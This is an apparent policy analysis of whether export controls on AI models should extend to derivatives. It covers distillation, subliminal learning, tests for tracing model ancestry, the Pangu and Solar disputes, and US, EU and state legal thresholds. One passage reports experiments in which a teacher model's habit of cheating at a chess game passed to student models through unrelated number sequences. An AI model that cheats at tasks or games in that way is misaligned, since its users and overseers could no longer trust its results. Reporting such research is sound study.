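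The White House said in its April 2026 memorandum that models from unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Defense One (2026) reported. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the White House added that these models can perform comparably on select benchmarks at lower cost. The DeepSeek student models fit that description well. So does Kimi K3, if it was partly distilled from Claude, since it did far worse than the strongest closed models in the July hacking tests.

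In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replies that the claim no longer consistently holds, citing the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1, a Chinese model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, the successor to GLM 5.1, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic commercially successful. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. But these comparisons reflect everything a laboratory did, not just its distillation. They also compare new Chinese models with the current frontier, when the relevant comparison is with the older model that served as teacher.

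Distillation doesn't make a student permanently inferior to its teacher. Interconnects recalls a period when Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model outperformed its larger Opus, and credits much of this to good distillation from Opus inside the company. The White House claim fairly describes most measured students, but a student can fall well short of its teacher's overall performance and still match it at the dangerous skill that led officials to control the teacher.

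### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also learn traits that don't appear in its teacher's answers. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, known as subliminal learning, in *Nature* in 2026. They told a model to love a certain animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and discarded everything except the numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named that animal much more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

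The likely reason is that whatever gives the teacher its preference also slightly changes which numbers it generates. A student that starts from the same weights can most easily reproduce those numbers by changing in the same way, which also gives it the preference as a side effect.

Dubiński and colleagues have shown that skills can pass this way too. They trained a teacher to count letters with 95.2 per cent accuracy, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and removed anything that mentioned spelling or counting letters. A student trained on the remaining answers improved from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent accuracy. In the original experiment, a comparison student trained on the unmodified model's answers stayed at 26.6 per cent. In another test, a teacher that habitually cheated at a computer chess game wrote number sequences. Students trained on those sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 per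 cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model.

Students picked up part of the random network's function only when they could see the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, which customers of a closed service can seldom see. From text alone, the students learned only the format of the answers. The researchers don't claim that the effect matters in commercial training.

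Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, call subliminal learning fragile. In their tests, a Qwen model's preference for wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to 50.4 per cent with an adapter of one size, but only to 22.0 per cent with a much larger one. The effect mostly disappeared when they changed the system prompt from the one used in training, and it vanished with full fine-tuning. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect with full fine-tuning, though in a very small model.

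The most important limit for export control is that the transfer depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the Qwen teacher's answers, its letter-counting accuracy stayed at 9.5 per cent, although it could learn the task when trained on it directly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found that animal preferences did not transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

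Tang and colleagues found that transfer between different models is possible but usually much weaker than between copies of the same model. They counted a student as affected if it favoured the animal more than every comparison student did. Between copies of the same small Pythia model, 97 per cent of students were affected, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia models that differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19 per cent were affected, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

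A rival laboratory that trains a model on Claude's answers probably gains little beyond what the answers contain. But when a firm holds a parent's weights and uses one version of the model to teach another, an inspector could read all the training text, find nothing dangerous, and still not know whether a dangerous skill had passed to the student.

### Which derivatives the rule fits

The principle of "same capability, same control" fits quantized copies best, provided they have at least 4 bits per weight. Officials can assume that such a copy does nearly everything its parent does. A bad quantization method can ruin a copy, but that harms only the copy's owner.

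Lightly fine-tuned models, and adapters loaded with the parent, usually keep most of the parent's general ability. When the rule is wrong for these models, it may well be too lenient, because a new skill or a missing safeguard can make a derivative more dangerous than its parent. The parent's control is therefore better treated as a minimum than as the final level of control.

The parent's capability is a less reliable guide to the derivative's when the derivative is quantized below 4 bits or has had extensive further training. Such a model may have lost some of the parent's abilities, or its maker may have added more capability than it inherited. Pruned and merged models could keep almost any share of the parent's capability, depending on what the maker removed or merged in.

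Distilled students are the weakest candidates for inheriting export controls. Among them, the strongest candidates are those that share the teacher's starting weights and learn from its probabilities, because they can acquire more than is visible in the training data. How much capability a student gains from purchased answers depends on its size, its earlier training and the subjects the answers covered.

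The Singapore firm's 35 GB model is therefore very probably about as capable as the 70-billion-weight parent. The second firm's student has 7 billion weights. DeepSeek's student of that size, trained on text chosen to teach reasoning, scored about 70 per cent as high as its teacher on AIME and GPQA Diamond. Officials would have to test the firm's student to learn whether it kept that much of any dangerous skill.

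## Whether descent from a controlled model can be proved

The Singapore firm could tell BIS that it had trained its 35 GB model from scratch. If control follows descent, officials need a way to check that claim. They can establish almost beyond doubt whether two models are related if they have both sets of weights, and they can often make a good case from the models' answers alone. The evidence is much weaker for the second firm's student model because it shares no weights with its teacher.

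In most of the tests, the tester tries to rule out an innocent explanation, called the null hypothesis, which is usually that the two models are unrelated. The stricter tests produce a p-value, the probability of a match at least as close as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true.

### Comparing weights

Developers start training from random weights. Two models that started from different random weights do not closely match weight by weight, even if they share an architecture and training text. Fine-tuning and quantization usually change each weight only slightly, so the derivative's weights still closely match its parent's.

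Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues built a test on this fact in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). Their null hypothesis is that the two models were trained from independent random starting weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and each unit has its own row of weights. The tester takes the same layer from both models and pairs every unit in one with a similar unit in the other. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is random, so unit 1 might go with unit 7,204. If one model comes from the other, unit 1 goes with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. The tester measures how closely the order of the paired units agrees between the models, converts the result into a p-value, and combines the p-values from all the layers.

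The researchers tried this test on 21 public models with the same 7-billion-weight architecture (210 pairs). It identified all 69 related pairs, with negligible p-values. One derivative, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than its parent, Llama 2, an increase of more than a third. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, and the test correctly treated them as unrelated.

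Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the tables that store a list of numbers for each token. They find the rotation that best turns one model's table into the other's. Under their null hypothesis, that rotation is random. If each table has n columns, and c measures how closely the rotation matches a simple one-to-one pairing of columns, the p-value is at most about

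n! × e^(−c²/2).

The n! accounts for all the pairings the tester could have picked. With 896 columns, c has to exceed about 102 before the match counts as evidence. In one experiment, a small Qwen model was given a new vocabulary and an empty table, then trained on 12 billion tokens. The new table still matched the original model's, with c at 325.9 and a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

Other methods reduce each model to a fingerprint, a short summary of its weights or internal activity, and compare the summaries. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most such methods rely on thresholds set from examples or on trained classifiers, so nobody can guarantee their false-alarm rates. The methods also vary in quality. Zhang and Goldstein compared their test with four earlier methods on a shared benchmark. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent of unrelated pairs,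 the earlier methods caught 37, 63, 94 and 99 per cent of the related pairs, and the new test caught all of them.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that identifies a model's parent by sampling 100 to 300 megabytes of the model instead of downloading all 15 GB. It named the right parent for all 13 derivatives in the main test and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. However, even if the comparisons were independent, 107 without a false alarm would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3 per cent.

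Some fingerprints are harder to match after pruning because pruning can change the model's shape. *AttnDiff* (2026) avoids much of this problem by comparing how models distribute attention over the same input.

| What the maker did to the parent | How well the match survived |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned it | Zhu and colleagues found every related pair. *SELF* (2025) reports that an older fingerprint missed some Llama 2 derivatives |
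| Quantized it to about 4 bits | Bin Adil and Aamir measured a similarity of 0.998 with the parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model |
| Pruned it | *AttnDiff* scored at least 0.988 on every pruned model, while some weight fingerprints collapsed |
| Merged it with others | Bin Adil and Aamir estimated shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 for three parents. The published recipe was 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 |
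| Built a larger model from it | Zhang and Goldstein found the link in two Qwen models |

The merging result depends on having a complete list of candidate parents. If some are missing, the tool can assign shares to more distant ancestors. *FNF* (2026), which compares models' internal activity, also traced a merged model to its sources.

A match shows that two models are related, but not which came first. Suppose an American company and a foreign firm each fine-tune the same published model, and the American company keeps its version secret and BIS controls it. The two versions will match strongly although neither descends from the other. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method can't reconstruct a family tree. *TokenPrint* (2026) ranked 33 candidate parents for five of DeepSeek's distilled students. It ranked the documented starting model first for one student and second, behind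 a close relative, for the other four.

### Comparing answers

If the seller hosts the model and keeps the file, officials can test the model only by prompting it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on derivatives still behaving more like their parent than unrelated models do. The natural null hypothesis is that the suspect model agrees with the alleged parent no more often than an unrelated model would. *Stemma* (2026) assumes that the tester can see the parent's scores for each possible next token but only the suspect's text. That suits export enforcement, since the owner of a controlled parent would often be willing to help. *Stemma* also assumes that nobody has altered the suspect to avoid detection, so error rates from such tests are best-case figures.

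*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a method that uses specially constructed prompts to recognise a model's descendants from text alone. The method recognised 94 per cent of the further-trained versions of Llama-3-8B and 88 per cent of the quantized ones, with no false alarms. For a Mistral model, it recognised 88 and 97 per cent respectively, with false alarms in 0.6 per cent of the quantization comparisons.

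*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that needs even less, comparing how often each token appears across many one-token answers. The test checks whether two services run the same model. Across 165 genuine and 27,060 false pairings, it rejected 7.3 per cent of the genuine ones and accepted 7.3 per cent of the false ones. An Nvidia model documented as a Llama derivative came out closer to Qwen models than to any Llama, apparently because heavy further training had erased its resemblance to Llama.

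An exact test is possible from answers too, if the parent's developer kept good records. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a model memorizes text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. Developers shuffle their training text, so a passage's position in that order should not affect the probability an unrelated model assigns to it. The tester samples passages from the parent's training data, measures the probability the suspect assigns to each, and checks whether it rises with the passage's position. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the parent's training run.

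The researchers tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion weights, and got p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The method normally requires the suspect model's token probabilities, but the researchers could estimate these from its text replies. It always requires the order of the parent model's training data, which few companies would publish. The researchers suggest disclosing only part of that order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

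### Traces of a teacher in its student

None of the weight tests applies to distillation from outputs. Zhu and colleagues count a student as independent of its teacher if the two began from different random weights. A tester has to look for the teacher's influence in the student's outputs instead.

A provider can make distillation easier to prove by watermarking its model's answers. In a common scheme, a secret key marks half the vocabulary as favoured at each point in the text, and the model chooses favoured tokens slightly more often. A student model trained on enough of that text may pick up the same bias. If the student's choices were unrelated to the key, about 5,000 of every 10,000 tokens would be favoured, with a standard deviation of 50, so a count of 5,300 would be very strong evidence of a connection. The tester needs the key and some of the student's text, but not the student's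 weights. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, caution that later training can often weaken or remove a watermark. A watermark also can't help with answers that the provider sold before adopting it.

The paper's own method needs no watermark, but it does need an earlier version of the student. The tester puts public questions to each candidate teacher, then calculates the average −log(probability) per token of each answer under the earlier version and under the student. Subtracting the student's figure from the earlier version's shows how much more predictable that teacher's writing has become. The teacher with the largest difference is the most likely source.

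Rawat and colleagues distilled 24 students and kept the 19 that had improved on their starting models. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19, and from ten candidates for seven public models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. But these results apply only when the true teacher is among the candidates. Officials would usually have to determine first whether any of the suspected models had taught the student.

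For that question, the null hypothesis is that the leading candidate beats the runner-up by no more than a threshold set from known cases. The test detected 13 of the 19 students, but only one of the seven that learned from a Llama model. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, the test never identified a wrong teacher if the known cases included other students of the true teacher, but it did so in 5 of 19 cases if they did not. On the public models, it detected six of the seven and made no false identifications.

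The method failed completely on the public models when it could use only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without its written reasoning. Companies that hide their models' reasoning to discourage distillation may therefore make distillation harder to prove. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a test that doesn't need the teacher's weights, but officials would have to obtain the student's.

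A correct match does not show how the text reached the student. The developer could have bought it, collected it from public websites, or taken it from another model that had learned from the same teacher. A match is also a poor measure of how much of the teacher's text the student learned from. In one experiment by Rawat and colleagues, the teacher was identifiable after 32 training examples, so BIS could not have used a positive result to tell whether a student had crossed the ten per cent threshold in 4E091.

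### False alarms among many models

If officials ran a test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate on 100,000 models unrelated to a controlled model, it would wrongly flag 1,000 of them. If they also tested 100 real derivatives and the test caught every one, 9 per cent of the 1,100 flagged models would be derivatives. At the 7.3 per cent error rate of *One Token Is Enough*, the test would wrongly flag 7,300 models.

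Blocking exports or imposing fines on that basis would be unreasonable. A flag from such a search could justify asking the developer for the weights or training records, but officials would still need enough staff to handle a thousand replies from innocent people.

The same test is much more useful on one firm that officials already suspect, entirely because of what they know beforehand. If they know that the Singapore firm received the parent's weights, and think its new model is equally likely to be a derivative or a fresh one, a positive result raises the probability that it is a derivative from 50 to 99 per cent.

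Officials can use exact weight tests to search many models because these tests allow a much stricter threshold. If officials act only on p-values below 10⁻⁸, they can expect 0.001 false alarms among 100,000 unrelated models. They would still have to distinguish descendants of the controlled model from its siblings, and they could search only models whose files they had.

### Pangu and Qwen, Solar and GLM

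On 4 July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu has 72 billion weights, about five times as many as the Qwen model, so Huawei would have had to expand the smaller model.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) measured how widely the attention weights vary in each layer and plotted this as a curve from the first layer to the last. The correlation between the Pangu and Qwen curves was 0.927. Unrelated pairs scored roughly 0.3 to 0.7, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost that HonestAGI also pointed to a notice in Huawei's published code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". The paper also alleged "potential fabrication in technical reporting".

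Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", that the lab had made key innovations in the design, and that Pangu was the first large model of its kind built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). A former employee claimed Pangu had reused elements of Qwen, according to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025). The Decoder reported that the analysis had disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained.

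Later research doesn't settle whether a score of 0.927 shows that Huawei reused Alibaba's weights. On Zhang and Goldstein's benchmark, HonestAGI's method caught 99 per cent of related pairs with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, but *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that the method also gave high scores to models of independent origin. The copyright notice suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which is different from reusing its weights. The score and the notice were good reasons to ask Huawei for its training records, but they don't prove that the model came from Alibaba's. Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu Pro MoE as a model of unclear origin in February 2026.

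A South Korean dispute ended much faster. On 1 January 2026 Seok-hyun Ko, the head of a Korean AI company, alleged that the startup Upstage had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model made by China's Zhipu AI. Upstage was competing in a government programme that required teams to train their models from scratch. Ko cited a 96.8 per cent similarity between certain sections of the two models' LayerNorm weights, a small set of numbers that scale the signals passing through a model.

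The next day, Upstage held a public session that was broadcast live and disclosed the model's entire training record, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. KoreaTechDesk says this included internal logs, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and experimental data. Ko apologised on 3 January. As with Pangu, some of the published code came from elsewhere. Upstage explained that it had reused open-source code for running the model, and it corrected the licence notice, according to Digital Today.

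Sionic AI, on the accusing side, then published a correction, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. Ko had used cosine similarity, which is high for any two lists of positive numbers that stay close to their average. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one rises and the other falls. Subtracting each list's average before comparing gives a correlation of −1. The same subtraction reduced the match between Solar and GLM from as high as 0.99 to about 0.01. A model known to derive from GLM still scored about 1.0, and an unrelated Microsoft model scored 0.02 against Solar.

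The original comparison with GLM would have looked much less alarming if it had included the unrelated Microsoft model, which also had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with Solar. Any agency that uses these tests should have to publish comparisons with unrelated models alongside its result.

### Records as evidence

Upstage could defend itself quickly because it had kept its records. For distillation in particular, records can show things that no test on the finished model can.

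A provider's logs record which accounts sent which requests, and when. Developers mostly detect distillation from account data and network addresses, and Anthropic's accusations in February 2026 also described accounts and exchanges. Logs can't prove that a customer trained a model on the answers. They are stronger evidence when combined with a distillation test, for example if a firm bought a billion tokens from a model shortly before releasing a student model that the test links to that model.

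A model card is the description that a developer publishes with a model. Hugging Face doesn't require a card to name the model's parent and doesn't verify the parent if one is named. Bin Adil and Aamir cite research finding that over 60 per cent of models on the site have no documented parent. Cards can also be wrong without any intent to deceive. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence that one widely studied Pythia model had been trained on a different version of its dataset from the one listed in its documentation.

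Signed training records would be harder to dispute. A developer could save checkpoints throughout training, record the order of the data, and have an outside party sign and date a digital summary of each file. The signature would prove that nobody had changed the record since, but not that the record was true when signed. An inspector could rerun a short stretch of training to see whether one checkpoint leads to the next, or use the test from Kuditipudi and colleagues to check whether the finished model shows traces of the recorded data order. The record would have to go back to the random starting weights, because a record that starts from an already trained model doesn't show where that model came from.

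Most people who fine-tune or merge models keep nothing like this. For them, the practical option is for the exporter to declare which models and outside training data it used. A declaration takes little effort, and the government can punish a false one. Officials could then spend their testing budget on exporters they had reason to doubt.

A strong match in the weights could create a presumption of descent that the exporter may rebut with training records. This would be less strict than the nuclear suppliers' replication clause, under which no evidence could overturn the presumption for at least 20 years. A rebuttable presumption would work reasonably well for quantized and fine-tuned copies, because the match is reliable and an honest developer should have records to show. It would do little about distilled students, because their weights don't match the original model's. The second firm's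 own record of its training data is the best evidence of what its student learned from, and the firm can leave the purchased answers out of that record.

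## Where inherited control could stop

Even if every developer kept honest records, officials would still have to decide how distant an ancestor can be before its controls no longer carry over. Most new models derive in some way from earlier ones, so a rule with no limit would eventually cover much of the industry.

### A chain of borrowed text

Suppose a company trains a closed model, A, with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Another developer trains model B with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and 20 per cent of that training uses text written by A. A third developer trains C with as much computation as B used, and 20 per cent of that training uses text written by B. A fourth makes D from C in the same way. A's share of D is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent.

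Under the 2025 US control, D's total would still have included all of A's training, because every link in the chain is above the rule's ten per cent line. Leaving aside the computation used to write the text, D's total would be

3 × 10²⁶ + 3 × (2 × 10²⁵) = 3.6 × 10²⁶.

An example in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule confirms that the count passes down a chain. If model A helps to train B and C, and both help to train D, A's operations count once toward D's total. After ten links, A's share would be about one ten-millionth, but the total would reach 5 × 10²⁶ because each developer adds operations and none are subtracted. The count would restart only if a developer in the chain published its model's weights or the text.

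However, the 0.8 per cent is a share of text, not of skill. If B learned from A how to break into computer networks and then taught C, D might have most of that ability or none of it. A long chain makes descent a worse guide to what the final model can do, but it doesn't make that model safe.

A single model can also have many direct derivatives. If people make ten derivatives of each model, the original has 1,110 descendants after three generations. Alibaba said in September 2025 that developers had made more than 170,000 models from its Qwen family. Most models on Hugging Face are listed without a parent, so counts that rely on declared ancestry are probably too low. Qwen's published weights were never under 4E091, but Alibaba's figure gives an idea of how many files a licensing office might face if a controlled model were as easy to get.

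### Five test cases

Applying each possible limit to the same five models makes the limits easier to compare. All five come from the 70-billion-weight parent model in the earlier examples, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens and whose weights a government controls.

- **A 4-bit copy** of the parent.
- **A medical fine-tune**, for which a firm trained the parent on another 100 million tokens of medical records.
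- **An adapter** trained on the same records, which its maker sells without the parent.
- **A student** with 7 billion weights. Its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, then on a billion tokens of answers bought from the parent's owner.
- **A web-text model** of the same size, trained on 15 trillion tokens from public websites. By chance, 0.1 per cent of that text consists of the parent's answers, which users had posted online.

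Inheritance without a limit would cover all five. A good limit should still cover the 4-bit copy and, in most cases, the medical fine-tune, since both keep nearly all of the parent's ability. It should release the web-text model, whose developer did nothing unusual. People will disagree about whether it should cover the student.

The last two cases are hard to separate because the web-text model learned from 15 billion tokens of the parent's answers, fifteen times as many as the student did.

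### Thresholds based on training

Inherited control could stop when the parent supplied less than a set share of a model's training. The de minimis rule sets a similar threshold based on prices. The purchased answers make up about one part in 15,000 of the student's training, while the parent's answers make up one part in 1,000 of the web-text model's. Any threshold low enough to subject the student to controls would therefore subject the web-text model to them too.

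Measuring only the last stage of training would separate them, because the student trained only on purchased answers in that stage. But the developer could reduce those answers' share to ten per cent by mixing in nine billion tokens of ordinary text. At the processor speed and price in the earlier examples, the extra training would cost a little over $500.

A government could instead stop controlling a modified model once its new maker has added enough training. The European Union has a similar threshold for a different purpose. Under its AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model has duties such as documenting how the model was made. In guidelines on the act, the European Commission (2025) proposed that someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The Commission expects a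 modification of that size to change the model significantly. It chose a fraction rather than a fixed amount because training on the same data takes more computation for a large model than for a small one.

A third of the 70-billion-weight parent's training compute is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or five trillion tokens of further training. The medical fine-tune used 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, about one fifty-thousandth of that. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that people who modify models will become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that the guidelines are not legally binding.

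The European threshold determines who is responsible for a modified model, but even above it, the original model's category affects how strict the duties are. If the original was in the act's strictest category, for models with "systemic risk", the Commission presumes that the modified version belongs there too.

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it does not. The parent in the examples took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so the lower figure would probably apply, and the threshold would drop from five trillion tokens to about 80 billion. The lower threshold is cautious in Europe, where crossing it brings new duties. If another government used the same test to release models from export control, a firm that knew less about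 the parent could free its model with less computation.

A firm could also pad the training by running, say, five trillion tokens through the model while making such small changes at each step that the weights hardly move. This would take about 1.5 million processor-hours and cost $2.9 million, which a large company or a government could afford but a hobbyist could not. Officials could require proof that the extra training had really changed the model, but then they would have to judge the model as well as count operations.

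The Commission treats distillation differently from BIS. Under its method, a developer who trains on text from another model, the teacher, counts the computation used to generate that text, unless the text is publicly accessible. If the developer generates 100 answers and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. The developer does not count the computation used to train the teacher. Under 4E091, a student trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations could have a total of 3.21 × 10²⁶ because the training of its closed teacher is included. The same student's total under the Commission's method is 2.1 × 10²⁵. Developers who merge models or start from existing weights, however, have to count the training that produced those weights.

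### California's derivatives

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used the term "covered model derivative". thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* quotes an earlier draft, under which a model stopped being a derivative once its maker had fine-tuned it with more than 25 per cent of the computation used for the original. BIS later chose the same percentage for part of its allowance for models made from published weights.

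The later text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), uses fixed numbers instead. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have made a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. Below that level, the result would have been a derivative, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that it did not pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. As in Europe, the threshold would mainly have moved responsibility from one company to another.

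If the parent were a covered model, the 4-bit copy would be a derivative, because the bill's definition includes unmodified copies and copies altered by means other than fine-tuning. The adapter would probably not be a derivative until somebody combined it with the parent. The definition does not mention distillation, so the student and the web-text model would be outside it.

The definition of a derivative has a drafting problem, which the medical fine-tune illustrates. It covers a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this excludes cheap fine-tuning such as the medical fine-tune, which cost about $58 in computation. At the same prices, $10 million pays for about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, so only fine-tuning between that figure and 3 × 10²⁵ would have produced a derivative. The drafters can hardly have meant to exclude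 nearly every existing fine-tuned model. A court might have corrected the wording, but an exporter would want a clearer rule.

The bill had one other limit worth copying. It excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software unless the model had "materially contributed" to the other software's ability to cause that harm. This test depends on what the parent model added, which is closer to the real concern than a count of operations, but it is much harder to apply before any harm has happened.

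### One generation only

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 extended control by only one generation of distillation. It defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, or a student model made from one of those by "knowledge distillation", if the student's own computation cost more than $5 million. A model distilled from that student was outside the definition, however capable it was.

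The cost floor would also have excluded the student in the test cases, even if its teacher had been large enough, because all its training, including the 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, would cost less than $1 million. The meaning of "distillation" might also have caused arguments. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that developers now commonly use distillation to create synthetic training data, which differs somewhat from the "knowledge distillation" that Google researchers developed in 2015.

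The amending bill, from the New York State Senate (2026), removed that clause when it repealed and replaced the whole article. The new definition counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but omits distillation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments brought the act into line with California's current law. Her complaint was about the whole bill, so it is weak evidence of what anyone thought about distillation.

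California's drafters left student models out, New York's legislators included them and then removed them, and the European Commission does not count a teacher model's training compute toward its student's total. Of these governments, only the United States would have counted all of it, under the rule it never enforced.

A one-generation limit would end inheritance in the long chain at B, leaving C and D free of A's controls. It works badly for derivatives that contain the parent's weights. The Singapore firm fine-tuned its model and then quantized it, so a literal count of generations would leave the finished file uncontrolled while controlling the larger one it came from. Anyone else could avoid the controls by changing a few weights, saving the file and then quantizing it. The limit makes more sense for distillation, where an extra generation takes real work and the model usually loses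 some ability.

### Time limits

Inherited control could end after a fixed period, as patents do. The nuclear suppliers set a period of at least 20 years for their presumption about copied plants. If the aim is to keep American developers ahead, 20 years would be far too long for AI models and two years would be more than enough, because Epoch AI puts the recent gap between closed and open-weight models at about four months.

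A time limit treats all five cases the same, so the web-text model and the 4-bit copy both stay controlled until the period ends. It caps the size of a controlled family and needs no tests or percentages. But the period would have to start from the original model's date. If each derivative started a new period, a developer who made one every year could unintentionally keep the family under control forever.

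If controls on derivatives ended after a fixed period, the parent's control would have to end at the same time. Otherwise, somebody could wait until derivatives were no longer controlled, quantize the parent, and export the copy. No fixed period suits a control aimed at biological weapons, because that danger does not fade over time.

### A way out for weak models

Under a capability floor, controls would no longer apply to a derivative that demonstrably can't do whatever led officials to control the parent. BIS tried to define such a floor in training operations when it exempted models below the level of the best published model. The European procedure relies more on evidence of what a model can do, and an export agency could adopt several of its features.

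In Europe, a provider whose model passes 10²⁵ operations can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The European Commission asks for benchmark results and puts the burden of proof on the provider, whose duties continue while the Commission considers the evidence. Safeguards that the provider has added or plans to add are not a reason to exempt the model. If the Commission accepts the argument and the facts then change substantially, the provider must notify it again.

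The rule on safeguards is particularly sensible for weights because recipients may be able to remove the safeguards. The rule on duties during the review would prevent a firm from exporting a model first and arguing afterwards.

The Commission expects its standard to rise as the best models improve, so a model could fall out of the strictest category without changing. This feature would transfer less well to export controls. A rising standard suits a policy of protecting a technological lead, but a control aimed at biological weapons needs a fixed one.

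On the test cases, the floor would keep the 4-bit copy and probably the medical fine-tune under control. Officials could test the adapter only by loading it with the parent, and the pair would nearly always meet the standard because the parent does. The student would be released if it was weak, as would the web-text model. Because a capability test can't show whether a model's dangerous capabilities came from its parent, a strong web-text model would stay under control over the 0.1 per cent of its text that came from the parent, even if its strength came from other sources.

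### Release on publication

Under the EAR, publication already ends most controls on the parent, and BIS extended much of that freedom to derivatives of published models in its 2025 rule. Stopping inherited control at publication would also deal with models trained on web text, since a developer who downloads 15 trillion tokens cannot be expected to know who or what wrote each page. The European Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data from its count for a similar reason: it "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data".

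It also makes evasion very easy. The student's developer could post the purchased answers online first, as under 4E091, and the holder of a 4-bit copy could post the file and claim that it was no longer controlled.

The government could refuse to recognise publication by someone who had no right to publish, so that a thief could not free stolen weights from control by posting them. But millions of people might already have copies, and requiring all of them to get a licence would do little except make their ordinary work illegal. A better version might exempt people who obtained a public file in good faith, but still allow punishment of the thief and anyone who arranged the posting in order to train on the posted weights. Officials would then have to prove what those people knew.

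### Particular buyers, and promises made in advance

Control could also depend on the buyer. As with the Huawei rule, a derivative might need a licence only when its maker knew that a listed company would receive it. The maker of the medical fine-tune could then sell it to a hospital in Vietnam with no paperwork about its ancestry. All five test models would remain in the family, but for most sales that would make no difference. If a listed company wanted the web-text model, somebody would still have to answer the hardest question, whether 0.1 per cent was enough. The limit would also fail if an unlisted company bought the model and passed it on to a listed one.

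Promises made in advance are more precise because the parties can say exactly which derivatives they mean, as some model licences already do. The licence for BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, and Google's terms for its earlier Gemma models both define derivatives to include a model trained on the original's outputs to "perform similarly" to it. This wording covers the student, whose developer bought the answers to imitate the parent, but not the web-text model, whose developer was not trying to imitate anything. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence is less restrictive. It lets people train other models on Llama's outputs but requires them to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name if they distribute it.

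These definitions are much harder to enforce than to write. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* argues that companies probably have no copyright in a model's outputs and perhaps none in its weights, which leaves many of their licences with little legal basis. When it appeared in 2024, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms. The terms also bind only the people who agreed to them, so a competitor that trains on answers a customer posted online has not breached them.

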